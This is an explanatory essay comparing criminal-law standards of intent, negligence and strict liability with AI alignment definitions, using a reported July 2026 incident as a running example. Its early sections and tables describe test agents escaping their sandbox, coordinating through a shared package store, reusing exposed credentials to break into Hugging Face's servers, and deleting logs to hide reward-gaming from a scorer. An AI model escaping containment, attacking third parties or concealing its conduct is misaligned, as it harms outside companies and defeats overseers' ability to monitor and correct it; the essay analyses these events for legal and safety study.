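# Guilty minds and strict liability: what the law's two standards imply for judging AI by intent or by effects

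## Two ways of judging conduct, in law and in AI alignment

For some wrongs, a court asks what the person meant to do, for others whether the person took enough care, and for a smaller group only whether the harm or the forbidden act occurred. Lawyers call the state of mind that a prosecutor must prove *mens rea* ("guilty mind"), and they call responsibility that needs no proof of intent or carelessness *strict liability*. Researchers in AI alignment, the field concerned with making AI systems act as people want, draw a similar line between a system that is trying to do right and a system that does not in fact act badly. Judges and legislators developed the legal standards with people and their firms in mind. It is an open question whether their reasons still hold when an AI system does the harm, and an incident in July 2026 gave that question practical importance.

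### The Hugging Face incident

In that month OpenAI was measuring how well several of its models could break into software. Its test, ExploitGym, gives an AI agent (a model that can run commands and carry out long tasks by itself) a program with a known flaw. The agent must exploit the flaw and retrieve a "flag", data that proves the break-in. OpenAI meant each agent to work alone in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the evaluation organisation METR, reports that about 1,200 agents found a way round the isolation. They left messages for one another in an internal store of software packages they could all reach, and sent more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July.

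On 10 July one agent found working credentials exposed on the internet for Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and posted them for the other agents. Early the next day the same agent discovered that uploading a specially built dataset made Hugging Face's server release unrelated data. By that afternoon agents were running their own commands on the company's servers. About 700 agents took part in the attack.

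Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported unauthorised access to some internal datasets and several credentials, but no sign of tampering with its public models and datasets. The company had already notified law enforcement, though it did not know whose AI agents were responsible. On 20 July OpenAI connected the intrusion to its own test, and it disclosed its involvement the next day. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI called the episode evidence that AI agents can now take "dangerous actions that no human directed".

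### The ladder of legal standards

The *Model Penal Code* has the most orderly list of the grounds for criminal liability. The American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and scholars, wrote it as a template for American legislatures. Open Casebook's *MPC culpability definitions* explains that the drafters wanted to replace older words such as "maliciously" and "wickedly", which had no fixed meaning, with four defined terms. The Code is not itself law, but many states have borrowed from it, and according to *Stated Culpability Requirements* (2022), these definitions have influenced American criminal law more than any other part of the Code.

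Suppose that waste from a factory kills the fish in a river. The manager acted *purposely* if he or she released the waste in order to kill the fish. A manager who only wanted to get rid of the waste, but was aware that the fish were practically certain to die, acted *knowingly*. *Recklessness* means consciously disregarding a substantial and unjustifiable risk, as when the manager has heard that a valve may be leaking and keeps the plant running. *Negligence* does not require awareness of the risk, so a manager who never thought about the valve was negligent if a reasonable person in that position would have. Under *strict liability*, which the Model Penal Code calls "absolute liability", the factory is legally responsible for the dead fish even if the manager inspected the valve every week and it burst anyway.

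The four mental states run from most to least blameworthy, and proof of a worse one always satisfies a requirement for a lesser one. For purpose, knowledge and recklessness, the prosecutor must prove the defendant's actual state of mind. For negligence, the court compares the defendant with a reasonable person, and for strict liability it makes neither inquiry. The Code reserves absolute liability mostly for "violations", its category of petty offences. The New Hampshire General Court's *General Requirements of Culpability* follows the same plan, requiring one of the four mental states for murder, felonies and misdemeanours but none for violations.

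The law also sets two thresholds for negligence. Criminal negligence under the Code requires a "gross deviation" from the care a reasonable person would take, while a civil claim requires only an ordinary failure to take reasonable care.

Criminal law, tort law and product liability rely on different parts of this ladder because they have different purposes. State officials bring criminal cases and must prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt, and a judge who punishes an offender means to leave them worse off. Philosophers disagree about the deeper purpose of criminal law, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theories of Criminal Law* sets out. Some think criminal courts exist to impose justified punishment, others to make suspected wrongdoers answer for what they did, and others to prevent wrongs. A conviction also condemns the offender by conveying publicly that the conduct reflects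 badly on them, which helps to explain why serious crimes usually require a guilty mind.

Tort law covers private wrongs such as careless injury, battery and deceit. The injured person sues, must show only that the claim is more likely true than not, and usually receives money. The same act can be both a crime and a tort. University of Iowa Pressbooks' *Introduction to Tort Law* gives the example of homicide, for which the state punishes the killer and the family can claim damages. Some torts require intent, but for most it is generally irrelevant, according to *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (2025), and in strict liability cases, such as those involving abnormally dangerous activities, the court also ignores the defendant's level of care. Oliver Wendell Holmes, the American jurist whose 1881 book *The Common Law* shaped the modern debate, concluded that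 liability exists to hold people responsible for the damage they cause and to deter them from creating dangers. He rejected compensating victims as the purpose because lawsuits are a very expensive way to do it, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theories of the Common Law of Torts*.

Product liability grew out of tort law and covers injuries from defective goods. American courts made it strict in the mid-twentieth century because injured people found it so hard to prove a manufacturer's negligence, as *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) explains. A manufacturer's intentions therefore do not matter. Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2023) point out in *Report of the 1st Workshop on Generative AI and Law* that manufacturers almost never intend the physical harm their defective products cause, but are liable for it anyway. The standard has become less strict for design defects,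 which are flaws in a product's plan, present in every unit, that make it less safe than the law requires. The claimant must now show that a reasonable alternative design existed, which brings the test closer to negligence.

### Intent and motive

To say that criminal courts judge people by their motives and civil courts by the effects of what they do would confuse motive with intent. Lawyers distinguish *intent*, what a person aims to bring about by an act, from *motive*, the further reason for wanting it. A son who gives his dying mother a fatal dose of morphine intends her death, and his motive is to end her pain. He can be guilty of murder because he intended her death, and his motive does not usually acquit him.

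Nineteenth-century judges told juries that they could convict without finding a motive, and that a religious or benevolent motive was no defence. In *The Rhetoric of Motive and Intent*, Binder (2002) traces the history of the maxim that motive is irrelevant to guilt, and argues that the distinction it draws between motive and intent is unstable. Twentieth-century scholars tried to draw this distinction in three ways. Some defined intent as what a person expects and motive as what the person desires, but this makes the maxim false, since many crimes depend on desires or purposes. Others called the immediate goal the intent and the remote goal the motive, which fails because most acts serve a chain of goals, each remote compared with the one before it. Still others reserved "intent" for the goals included in the definition of the offence, which makes the maxim true only by definition.

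The rule that motive is irrelevant to guilt also has many exceptions. Hessick (2006), in *Motive's Role in Criminal Punishment*, notes that some offences require proof of motive, that motive forms part of several defences, and that it has long counted at sentencing, where hate crime laws have enlarged its role. Kaufman (2003), in *Motive, Intention, and Morality in the Criminal Law*, defends the orthodox rule but accepts that a legislature can write motive into the definition of a crime. Guilt therefore usually depends on intent rather than motive, though motive may affect the sentence.

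### Intent alignment and impact alignment

Alignment researchers use some of the same words with different meanings. Paul Christiano, in *Clarifying “AI Alignment”* (2018), called an AI system aligned with an operator H if it "is trying to do what H wants it to do". Christiano compares such a system to a human assistant who tries as hard as possible and still makes mistakes, perhaps by misunderstanding an instruction or failing to foresee a side effect. An assistant who buys apples in the belief that H likes them counts as aligned even if H prefers oranges. Knowing H better would make the assistant more useful but no more aligned. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Christiano used the more specific name "intent alignment" for this property.

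Carlsmith (2022), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, observes that a system meets the definition only if it has something like a hypothesis about what H wants and acts on it. A system that merely happens to want the same things as H does not qualify.

In legal vocabulary, the assistant's *intent* is to buy apples, and the wish to serve H is the *motive*. Christiano describes alignment as a statement about the assistant's motives. "Intent alignment" is therefore largely about motive, which a criminal court sets aside. A human assistant who breaks into a shop to steal oranges, believing that H would want this, is aligned with H but still guilty of burglary. Alignment with H also doesn't guarantee anything to other people. *Aligned with Whom?* (2022) points out that an operator may want something that seriously harms others, and a system that tries to deliver it still meets Christiano's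 definition.

Evan Hubinger, another alignment researcher, offered a different pair of definitions in 2020. An agent is *impact aligned* if it takes no action that "we would judge to be bad", problematic, dangerous or catastrophic. It is *intent aligned* if "the optimal policy for its behavioral objective is aligned with humans". The behavioural objective is the goal that an ideal observer would infer from the agent's behaviour, and the optimal policy is the course of action that would best serve that goal. If an intent-aligned agent pursued its apparent goal without mistakes, then, people would not judge any of its actions to be bad.

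Hubinger connected the two properties through a third, capability robustness, which means pursuing the behavioural objective competently even in unfamiliar conditions. An agent with an acceptable objective and capability robustness will be impact aligned. The reverse does not follow, since an agent with a bad objective may stay harmless because it lacks the opportunity to do harm.

Impact alignment differs from strict liability, although neither depends on what the actor was aiming at. Hubinger's wording concerns *actions* that people would judge bad, and a good action can have a bad outcome. If a medical system recommends the standard drug to a patient who then dies of an allergy that no available test could have revealed, somebody might be liable for the death under a strict rule, but few people would call the recommendation a bad action. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*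 (2026) similarly argues that harm alone cannot establish misalignment. An aligned system may cause harm by accident and a misaligned one may happen to cause none, and unless somebody specifies the relevant intention beforehand, almost any bad result can be called "unintended" afterwards. A court also has rules for settling who judges, whereas *Aligned with Whom?* notes that Hubinger's "we" could mean the operators or all of humanity, with no indication of how much agreement is necessary.

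Hubinger's intent alignment differs from criminal intent in another way. A prosecutor must prove the aim a defendant actually had on a particular occasion, whereas Hubinger's test can depend on conduct that never takes place. For example, a scheduling assistant's behaviour might reveal a single goal, a calendar without clashes, when it has only moved a few meetings. Pursuing that goal perfectly might include cancelling every appointment and locking colleagues out, so the assistant is not intent aligned, yet a prosecutor would have no act to charge. The test also does not depend on a felt wish or motive, since the observer infers the goal from behaviour.

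### Aim, harm and the place of negligence

The table below separates the aim of an act from any harm that follows. An aim is "good" here if the actor is honestly trying to do something that its principal (the person or organisation it acts for) wants and that wrongs nobody else.

| | No harm follows | Harm follows |
|---|---|---|
| **Good aim** | AI: an agent in the ExploitGym test reads the message board and declines to join the attack. Human: an assistant buys the fruit that the employer wanted. | AI: a chatbot that is trying to answer truthfully makes a false and damaging claim about a real person. Human: a farmer tries to stop a hayrick from catching fire, makes a fire more likely, and the flames reach a neighbour's cottages. |
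| **Bad aim** | AI: an agent deletes log files to hide its cheating, but they are not the record that matters. Human: a witness sets out to lie and by accident tells the truth. | AI: an agent joins the attack on Hugging Face. Human: a thief takes another person's savings. |

Three of the AI examples come from the July incident. OpenAI found that some agents "walked away" from the message board, and one reasoned in writing that the activity was clearly unethical. METR reports that agents deleted log files because they feared an automated scorer would see how they had obtained their flags, although OpenAI's version of the test did not include that check. Such an agent is not impact aligned, because people would judge the deletions bad even though they hurt nobody. The agents that attacked Hugging Face belong under "bad aim" because most wanted to learn how to trick the scorer, not because they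 wished the company ill. The chatbot example is adapted from a case described by Cooper and colleagues, who observe that a language model can produce statements that would be defamatory if a human made them, without any human having intended them.

The example of the witness goes back to Augustine, who preached that a person who speaks with an inclination to falsehood sins even if the words are true. Binder reports that one account of the origins of *mens rea* starts from this sermon. The farmer was the defendant in the leading case on negligence. Someone had warned him that his hayrick might ignite, and he took steps that increased the danger. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the court accepted that he had acted to the best of his abilities but still held him liable, because the standard was what a reasonable person would have done.

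Negligence has no row or column of its own in the table. It does not depend on intent, since the farmer's good aim does not excuse him, and harm alone is not enough to establish it. If he had taken every reasonable step and the rick had caught fire anyway, he would be in the same cell of the table but would not have been negligent. The court judges his conduct by what was knowable at the time. Impact alignment comes closest to this standard because it too concerns actions, but Hubinger's definition does not specify whether to judge an action by what was foreseeable or with hindsight. It approaches a negligence standard if foresight is the measure, and is closer to strict liability if hindsight is.

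*Alignment of Language Agents* (2021) describes a way of dividing the alignment problem into intent and competence, on which a system that means well may still make mistakes. The farmer's failure would be one of competence. A negligence court does not allow that division, and treats poor judgement as fault if a reasonable person would have judged better, however sincerely the defendant tried.

### The system and its developer

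Each standard can be applied to the AI system or to the company behind it, and the results may differ. The company may be the *developer*, which trains the model, or the *deployer*, which puts it to use; in the July 2026 incident, OpenAI was both. After OpenAI came forward, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, said he strongly believed there was "no malicious intent" on OpenAI's part, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. That judgement concerns the company's state of mind and leaves open what the agents were aiming at, whether OpenAI took reasonable care to contain them, and whether OpenAI should pay even if it did. The Record added that the incident was likely to raise questions about liability.

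In practice, judging an AI system means deciding what to do with it. The developer can retrain it, restrict what it may do or withdraw it. OpenAI quarantined the weights (the numbers that determine how a model behaves) of the model that drove most of the attack, paused part of the training of its newest models, and stepped up training against the behaviours that had contributed to the incident.

A civil court can order a company to pay damages or stop an activity, and a criminal court can convict and fine it. The *Model Penal Code* includes corporations in its definition of a "person" where relevant, and does not mention machines. Under vicarious liability, a company may also have to answer for a wrong that somebody else committed on its behalf, as an employer does for an employee. Quarantining a model may protect the next target but does not compensate Hugging Face. Damages would, but they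 would leave the model as it was unless the expense led its developer to change it.

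## How criminal law grades a guilty mind, and why it requires one

A criminal court can imprison people as well as fine them, and for the same harm, the length of the sentence depends largely on the offender's state of mind. The *Model Penal Code*, for example, divides homicide by state of mind and sets a maximum prison term for each kind.

### One death, five states of mind

Suppose a landlord lets a flat with a gas heater, and the tenant dies of carbon monoxide poisoning because the heater's flue is blocked. The offences in the table come from H2O's *Model Penal Code (MPC) Article 210 (Criminal Homicide)*, and the maximum sentences come from the 1962 text of the *Model Penal Code*.

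| State of mind | What the landlord did | Offence | Ordinary maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Blocked the flue in order to kill the tenant | Murder | Life |
| Knowledge | Sealed the flue to keep rain out, aware that the tenant was practically certain to die | Murder | Life |
| Recklessness | Heard from a gas fitter that the flue was probably blocked, and put off the repair to save money | Manslaughter | Ten years |
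| Negligence | Ignored the flue for ten years and never thought about the danger, which any reasonable landlord would have noticed | Negligent homicide | Five years |
| No fault | Had the flue inspected every year, but a bird nested in it just after the last inspection | None | None |

Purpose and knowledge lead to the same conviction, so a killer who knew the act would cause death is guilty of murder even if the death was only a side effect. A reckless killing can also be murder if it shows extreme indifference to human life, as when someone plays Russian roulette by pointing the gun at another person. Murder becomes manslaughter if the killer acted under an extreme emotional disturbance that has a reasonable explanation.

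The reckless landlord and the negligent one exposed the tenant to the same danger, but the reckless one was aware of it, which doubles the maximum sentence. Both convictions also require that the landlord had a legal duty to keep the heater safe, because the Code punishes a failure to act only where the law imposes a duty.

A single act can combine several mental states, because the Code applies its definitions to each element of an offence separately. A man who deliberately shoots a stranger because he carelessly believes he must to save his own life kills on purpose, but is only negligent about whether he needs to. The least blameworthy state determines the grade, so the Code treats him as a negligent killer. If the definition of a crime mentions no mental state, the prosecutor must prove at least recklessness.

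Herbert Wechsler, the Code's chief drafter, counted 34 states that had enacted new criminal codes under its influence by 1983, though some borrowed much more from it than others.

### The presumption that a crime requires a guilty mind

Congress has not enacted a general default rule like the Code's, and many federal criminal statutes either don't specify a mental state or do so unclearly. Judges then presume that Congress meant to require one. Four Supreme Court cases show what the presumption covers.

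The U.S. Supreme Court case *Morissette v. United States* (1952) concerned Joseph Morissette, a scrap collector who found heaps of rusting bomb casings while hunting deer on an Air Force practice range in Michigan. He took three tons of them in broad daylight, flattened them with a tractor and sold them for $84. He told investigators that he had thought they were abandoned. The trial judge refused to let the jurors consider this, and they convicted him of stealing and "knowingly converting" government property.

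The Supreme Court reversed the conviction. Justice Robert Jackson wrote that theft had required a guilty mind for centuries, and that Congress's silence did not remove the requirement. Dropping it would make convictions easier and take away a protection that defendants had always had. Jackson added that if the government had instead brought a civil suit for the value of the casings, Morissette's good faith would not have helped him, because an innocent mistake does not entitle anyone to keep another person's property.

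In *Staples v. United States* (1994, on Justia), the Supreme Court held that prosecutors had to prove Harold Staples knew his rifle could fire automatically. Federal agents had found an AR-15 in his home that somebody had modified to fire that way, which made it a machine gun that he should have registered. Staples testified that it had never fired automatically while he owned it. The trial judge told the jury that he only had to know that he had a dangerous device of a kind likely to be regulated. The Supreme Court disagreed because Americans have long owned guns lawfully, so owning one does not warn a person that a crime may be involved. It also doubted that Congress would threaten "entirely innocent" owners with ten years in prison.

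Anthony Elonis posted violent rap lyrics on Facebook after his wife left him. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Elonis v. United States* (2015), the lyrics threatened his wife, his co-workers, an FBI agent and a local school. A jury convicted him on the basis that a reasonable person would have read the posts as threats. SCOTUSblog's *Elonis v. United States* (2015) records that the Supreme Court reversed the conviction by eight votes to one. The extract in Indiana Courts' *Elonis v. US* (2015) explains that a "reasonable person" test is familiar in tort law, but a crime conventionally requires awareness of some wrongdoing. The majority did not decide whether recklessness would be enough to convict.

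*Ruan v. United States* (2022) applied the presumption to doctors. Federal law forbids anyone to "knowingly or intentionally" dispense controlled drugs "except as authorized", and a prescription is authorised only if the doctor issues it for a legitimate medical purpose in the usual course of practice. A court had sentenced Xiulu Ruan, an Alabama doctor, to more than 20 years in prison for unlawfully prescribing opioids. The Supreme Court held that once a doctor produces evidence of authorisation, prosecutors must prove that the doctor knew or intended that the prescription was unauthorised. Justice Stephen Breyer reasoned that authorisation separates useful medical work from drug dealing. He rejected the government's proposal that a doctor should escape conviction only by making an objectively reasonable effort to comply, because guilt would then depend on the mind of a hypothetical reasonable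 doctor instead of the defendant's own.

All four defendants had deliberately done the physical act but disputed that they knew the fact that made it criminal: that the casings still had an owner, that the rifle fired automatically, that the posts were threatening, or that the prescriptions were unauthorised. The presumption requires a guilty mind with respect to that fact. It does not usually require knowledge of the law itself, and Congress can override it. For a limited class of offences, mostly regulatory ones, courts also read a statute that mentions no mental state as requiring none.

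Under the presumption, a jury may still disbelieve a defendant who claims to have made a mistake. Jackson noted that the jurors could have disbelieved Morissette, who knew he was on government land and never asked permission. They could also have believed him, because he had acted openly and confessed at once. They had to infer his intent from everything he did, and an observer would have to infer an AI system's intent the same way.

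### Wilful blindness

A knowledge requirement would be easy to evade if people could escape guilt by avoiding information. For example, a courier might accept a large sum to carry a locked suitcase across a border, strongly suspect that it contains drugs, and decide not to look. The *Model Penal Code* treats people as knowing a fact if they are aware of a high probability that it exists, unless they actually believe that it does not. A courier who sincerely believed the suitcase held clothes would therefore lack knowledge, however foolish the belief.

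The Supreme Court set out a test for wilful blindness in *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), a civil patent case that borrowed the doctrine from criminal law. A manufacturer had copied a competitor's deep fryer, then asked a lawyer to check for patents without mentioning the copying. The Court held that wilful blindness requires both a belief that the fact probably exists and deliberate steps to avoid confirming it. Merely failing to ask is at most recklessness or negligence. The doctrine could matter to an AI developer that strongly suspects a model is dangerous and cancels the test that would settle the question.

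### Attempts

The law of attempts punishes criminal intent even when no harm results. Under the *Model Penal Code*, a person is guilty of an attempt after doing everything they expect to cause the forbidden result, or after taking a "substantial step" towards the crime that strongly corroborates their criminal purpose. Lying in wait for a victim, scouting the place, or carrying tools specially made for the crime can qualify. Only thinking about a crime is not a crime. A person who abandons an attempt completely and voluntarily has a defense, but a burglar who leaves because a police car has arrived does not.

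An attempt can be criminal even if it could never have succeeded. A pickpocket who reaches into an empty pocket is guilty of attempted theft, and a man who shoots a corpse he believes is a sleeping enemy is guilty of attempted murder. Under the Code, their guilt depends on the circumstances as they believed them to be. Similarly, some of the AI agents in the July 2026 incident deleted log files to deceive an automated check that OpenAI's version of the test did not include.

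Under the Code, if an attempt is so unlikely to succeed that neither the conduct nor the person is a danger to the public, the judge can reduce the grade of the offence or, in extreme cases, dismiss the case. A man who tries to kill a neighbour by sticking pins in a doll could receive this leniency, even though he intends a death as much as a poisoner does. This suggests that the Code's drafters cared about intent partly as a sign of danger.

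### Harm and moral luck

If the tenant spends the night elsewhere, each landlord's liability falls, even though her mind and conduct are the same. The landlord who blocked the flue in order to kill faces a maximum of ten years instead of life, because the Code grades attempted murder one level below murder. The reckless landlord did not intend or expect a death, so she has not attempted to cause one. Her offence is recklessly endangering another person, which carries a maximum of one year instead of the ten she would have faced if the tenant had died. The negligent landlord has committed neither offence.

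Thomas Nagel and Bernard Williams named this problem "moral luck" in a pair of papers in 1976. Nagel observed that ordinary moral judgements constantly violate the common belief that people are to blame only for what they control. A gunman's guilt, for example, seems to depend on whether a bird flies into the path of his bullet. Ignoring results would not solve the problem, because luck also affects people's situations and temperaments. Nagel feared that discounting everything outside a person's control would leave almost nothing to judge, and he offered no solution.

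Williams imagined a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. The driver will feel what Williams called "agent-regret", which a bystander does not feel, and we would think less of him if he did not feel it. This explains why results matter to the person who caused them, but it gives little support to harsher sentences, since the driver feels agent-regret without deserving any punishment.

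Philosophers have tried to justify the law's heavier sentences for killers who succeed, or at least to narrow the objection to them. Norvin Richards argued in 1986 that results are evidence of what a person deserves, because a killer who succeeds has often been more determined or more careful than one who fails. That may be true on average, but it doesn't distinguish two equally determined gunmen when a bird saves one of the victims. Michael Zimmerman argues that the successful gunman is responsible for more things but is no more blameworthy. On this view, it makes sense for him to owe compensation that the other does not, but the difference in their prison terms is still unjustified.

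David Lewis (1989) suggested that punishing attempted murder less than murder works like a lottery. Everyone who tries to kill runs the same risk of the heavier sentence, and whether the victim dies decides who receives it. In one sense, exposure to that risk is the punishment, and they all receive it equally. Lewis was unsure whether such a lottery would be just, but argued that the existing practice is no worse than an open lottery would be. The criminal law scholar Sanford Kadish concluded in 1994 that no rational argument supports punishing people less because the harm by chance did not occur.

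The Code's drafters went most of the way towards Kadish's position. For all but the gravest felonies, they gave an attempt the same grade as the completed crime, so attempted theft carries the same maximum sentence as theft. They reasoned that an offender who fails through bad luck is about as dangerous as one who succeeds. They graded attempts at the gravest felonies lower because people who attempt a crime expect to succeed, so a lower penalty for failure hardly weakens the deterrent and lets the state use its most severe sentences less often. This is a reasonable argument for limiting severe punishment, but it does not show that offenders who fail deserve less, and the gap between murder and attempted murder is hard to defend as a matter of desert.

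### Four reasons for requiring a guilty mind

The most familiar reason for requiring a guilty mind is desert. On this view, punishment is justified only if the offender deserves it, and what people deserve depends on their minds. Kleinfeld, in *Why the Mind Matters in Criminal Law*, traces the idea to Immanuel Kant, who held that only a good will is good without qualification. We don't blame a volcano for erupting or a snake for biting. We also describe the same bodily movement differently depending on what we think the person had in mind, saying that Peter "tripped" into Paul or that he "pushed" him.

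Desert explains why the landlord who had the flue inspected goes free and why the one who wanted the tenant dead faces the longest sentence. Punishing the negligent landlord is harder to justify by desert, because she never chose to endanger anyone. Some philosophers say she deserves punishment for caring too little about her tenant, while others think the criminal law should not punish negligence. Desert also fits poorly with the rule that motive is irrelevant to guilt, since a son who kills his dying mother to end her pain surely deserves less punishment than one who kills her for an inheritance.

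Kleinfeld gives a different reason why blame and punishment matter. Someone who deliberately assaults another person conveys that the victim does not count and that the rule against violence does not hold. By punishing the attacker, the community reaffirms the victim's worth and the rule. Someone who collides with another person by accident conveys neither message, so the community does not need to respond this way. But Kleinfeld admits that a community can also reaffirm its values by punishing a scapegoat. Kleinfeld therefore also treats the guilty mind as a requirement of individual justice, which brings back part of the desert argument.

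The British legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart defended the requirement without relying on moral blame. In essays collected as *Punishment and Responsibility* (1968), he argued that it is unfair to punish people who lacked the capacity or a fair opportunity to obey. He thought criminal law should let people learn the penalties for their choices in advance and decide for themselves whether to obey, which leaves them more freedom than a system that simply controlled them. This argument applies even to laws with little moral content, such as a rule about registering firearms. If Staples had no reason to suspect that his rifle fired automatically, he never had a real opportunity to comply.

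Hart's argument supports requiring a minimum level of fault better than it supports grading fault by degree. The negligent landlord could have had the flue checked, so she had a fair chance to obey the law, and Hart thought that punishing negligence could be just if the offender was capable of taking care. Someone who killed on purpose had the same chance, so a further reason is needed to justify giving the landlord a shorter sentence.

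A guilty-mind requirement also benefits people who are never prosecuted. If people could commit crimes by accident, even careful people would worry about doing lawful things, and some would stop. A doctor who feared 20 years in prison for an honest misjudgement might refuse opioids to patients in severe pain. The Supreme Court relied on a similar concern in *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023), which settled for threats the question that *Elonis* had left open. The Court required at least recklessness because people might otherwise avoid lawful speech for fear of misjudging how others would understand it.

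The strength of this reason depends on the size and likelihood of the penalty. Few people would worry much about a small fine for unintentionally breaching a food regulation, and some caution among food sellers may be welcome. A negligence standard may also relieve most of the fear of accidental guilt without requiring proof of *purpose*. A driver who knows that only gross carelessness is criminal, for example, can feel reasonably secure.

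The remaining reason treats intent as information. Steven Shavell and Richard Posner each developed an economic version of it in 1985. Shavell argued that because prison is expensive for society and a burden on the prisoner, the state should use it only where fines would not deter. Suppose an offender expects to gain $10,000 from a crime and has a one-in-ten chance of being caught. A fine must exceed $100,000 to deter the crime, because the offender would pay it only one time in ten. An offender who owns only $50,000 could not pay a large enough fine.

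Intent helps to identify such cases. People who are trying to cause harm are more likely to cause it than careless people are, usually gain more from it, and are more likely to plan how to escape detection. Posner added that a severe sentence for deliberate theft discourages nothing of value, whereas the same sentence for accidents would make people too cautious in useful activities such as driving.

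Intent also helps predict what a person will do next. Someone who tried to poison a colleague and failed may well try again, while someone who mixed up two bottles probably will not. The U.S. Supreme Court quoted Oliver Wendell Holmes on this distinction in *Morissette*: "Even a dog distinguishes between being stumbled over and being kicked." The distinction is useful to the dog even without considering what either person deserves, because a person who has kicked it once is more likely to do so again.

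Intent is an imperfect predictor of danger, however. A woman who kills an abusive husband may never be dangerous to anyone else, while a habitually careless driver endangers strangers every day. If prediction were the only reason for requiring a guilty mind, judges could ignore intent whenever they had better evidence of danger, and could imprison dangerous people before they did anything wrong. Criminal law forbids that on grounds of desert and Hart's fair opportunity.

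Economists also sometimes argue that punishing blameless people is pointless because they cannot be deterred. In Kleinfeld's example, a surgeon's patient dies despite skilful and justified treatment, and there is nothing to deter because we would not want the surgeon to act differently. Hart had already identified a gap in this argument, which goes back to Jeremy Bentham. Punishing the surgeon might still deter other people by removing their hope of avoiding conviction with a false excuse. Whether it would do more good than harm is an empirical question, so deterrence alone does not guarantee that blameless people go unpunished.

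### Which reasons depend on the actor

The argument from desert applies only to an actor whom it makes sense to blame. Hart's argument applies only to one that can choose whether to obey and has interests of its own, since punishment could not otherwise be unfair to it. Freedom from fear matters only to those who can anticipate punishment and change their plans. Philosophers disagree about whether any AI system meets these conditions. The people who run and work for an AI company clearly meet them, so all three reasons for requiring a guilty mind apply to them as they did to Morissette and Ruan.

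The economic argument's claims about deterrence apply only to an actor that responds to the threat of a penalty, as a company or its managers may. For its claims about prediction to hold, the aim behind one act only has to be a guide to later acts. On that basis, a developer could treat a model that deliberately deceived its users differently from one that misled them by mistake, without deciding whether either deserves blame or punishment.

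The *Model Penal Code* contains a human example of this separation. A defendant whose mental illness excludes responsibility is acquitted, because punishment would be undeserved, but the judge must then commit him or her to an institution. Release depends on whether the person is still dangerous. The Code's later explanatory notes express doubt that automatic commitment is constitutional. A person who deserves no punishment still has rights against confinement. For an AI model, the predictive reason also requires that the aims people infer from its behaviour be stable enough to forecast what it will do next.

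## When criminal law convicts without a guilty mind

A shopkeeper who sells contaminated milk may be guilty of a crime even if he had no reason to suspect that anything was wrong with it. Lawyers call such crimes *public welfare offences*, and they are the main exception to the presumption that a crime requires a guilty mind. They cover food, medicines, alcohol, pollution, building safety and traffic. They are attractive for cases of harm by AI because the prosecutor does not have to find a guilty mind in the AI system or among the many people who built it.

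### The grounds for public welfare offences

In 1814, English judges held that a trader had to know that food was impure to be guilty of selling it. But in 1846 they held a dealer liable for adulterated tobacco, although he had no reason to suspect the adulteration. Baron Parke, one of the judges, accepted that an innocent man might suffer, but thought the public would suffer more if officials had to prove knowledge in every case, because they would seldom succeed. American courts soon followed, beginning in 1849 with the case of a Connecticut tavern-keeper who had sold drink to a habitual drunkard.

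The U.S. Supreme Court recounted this history in *Morissette*, the case about the bomb casings, to explain why theft was different. Justice Jackson traced the new offences to the industrial revolution, when powerful machines, fast traffic, crowded cities and the wide distribution of goods meant that one careless business could injure many people. According to the Heritage Foundation's *The Mistaken Belief That All Strict Liability Crimes Are Morally Objectionable*, the theory was that private lawsuits could not adequately compensate for harm on this scale, so the government had to reduce it. In *United States v. Greenbaum*, a federal court reasoned that legislators could justifiably drop the guilty mind requirement where an offence can cause widespread injury and having to prove knowledge would make the law almost impossible to enforce.

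These grounds explain why a government wants easier convictions, but not why it is fair to convict someone who did nothing wrong. On fairness, Jackson noted that the penalties were usually small and that a conviction did no grave damage to a person's reputation. He added that the defendant could usually have prevented the violation with no more care than society might reasonably expect from someone who had taken on that responsibility. For example, a dairy owner chooses to enter the milk trade and can inspect the milk, while customers cannot test every bottle.

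The word "usually" allows for exceptions, such as the dairy owner who inspected everything and was unlucky. The legal scholar Francis Sayre, whose 1933 article *Public Welfare Offenses* Jackson cited, warned that substantial punishment for morally innocent people would outrage the community enough to make the law unenforceable. On this view, strict offences are tolerable only if the penalties are light.

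### Company officers and the defence of powerlessness

In *United States v. Dotterweich* (1943), the U.S. Supreme Court confirmed that the people who run a company can be guilty of these offences, as well as the company. The Buffalo Pharmacal Company bought drugs from manufacturers, repacked them under its own label and shipped them to other states. Prosecutors charged the company and its president, Dotterweich, with shipping mislabelled and adulterated drugs. The jurors could not agree about the company but convicted Dotterweich. An appeal court reversed his conviction because it thought only the company could be guilty.

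The Supreme Court disagreed. Justice Felix Frankfurter wrote that the offence extended to everyone with a "responsible share" in the forbidden shipment, whether or not they knew they were doing wrong. He acknowledged that this could be hard on them, but Congress had preferred to place the risk of bad drugs on people who could at least find out about the conditions of the trade, rather than on a "wholly helpless" public. He added that if only companies were fined, some would treat the fines as a licence fee for an illegitimate business. The statute did exempt traders from prosecution if they had a signed guarantee from their supplier.

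Frankfurter declined to define who had a responsible share, and trusted the good sense of prosecutors, judges and juries to decide. Justice Frank Murphy objected in dissent that guilt is personal. Nobody had claimed that Dotterweich knew about the adulterated drugs, and Murphy thought Congress would have to say plainly that it wanted such a person convicted.

The U.S. Supreme Court's *United States v. Park* (1975) set a limit on this liability. John Park was president of Acme Markets, a food chain with 36,000 employees, 874 shops and 16 warehouses. In 1970 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) wrote to him about rodents in the Philadelphia warehouse. The next year its inspectors found rat and mouse droppings throughout the Baltimore warehouse. In 1972 they found that conditions there had improved but some food was still contaminated. Acme pleaded guilty. Park argued that he had delegated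 sanitation to dependable subordinates and could have done nothing more constructive. The jury convicted him on five counts, and the judge fined him $50 for each.

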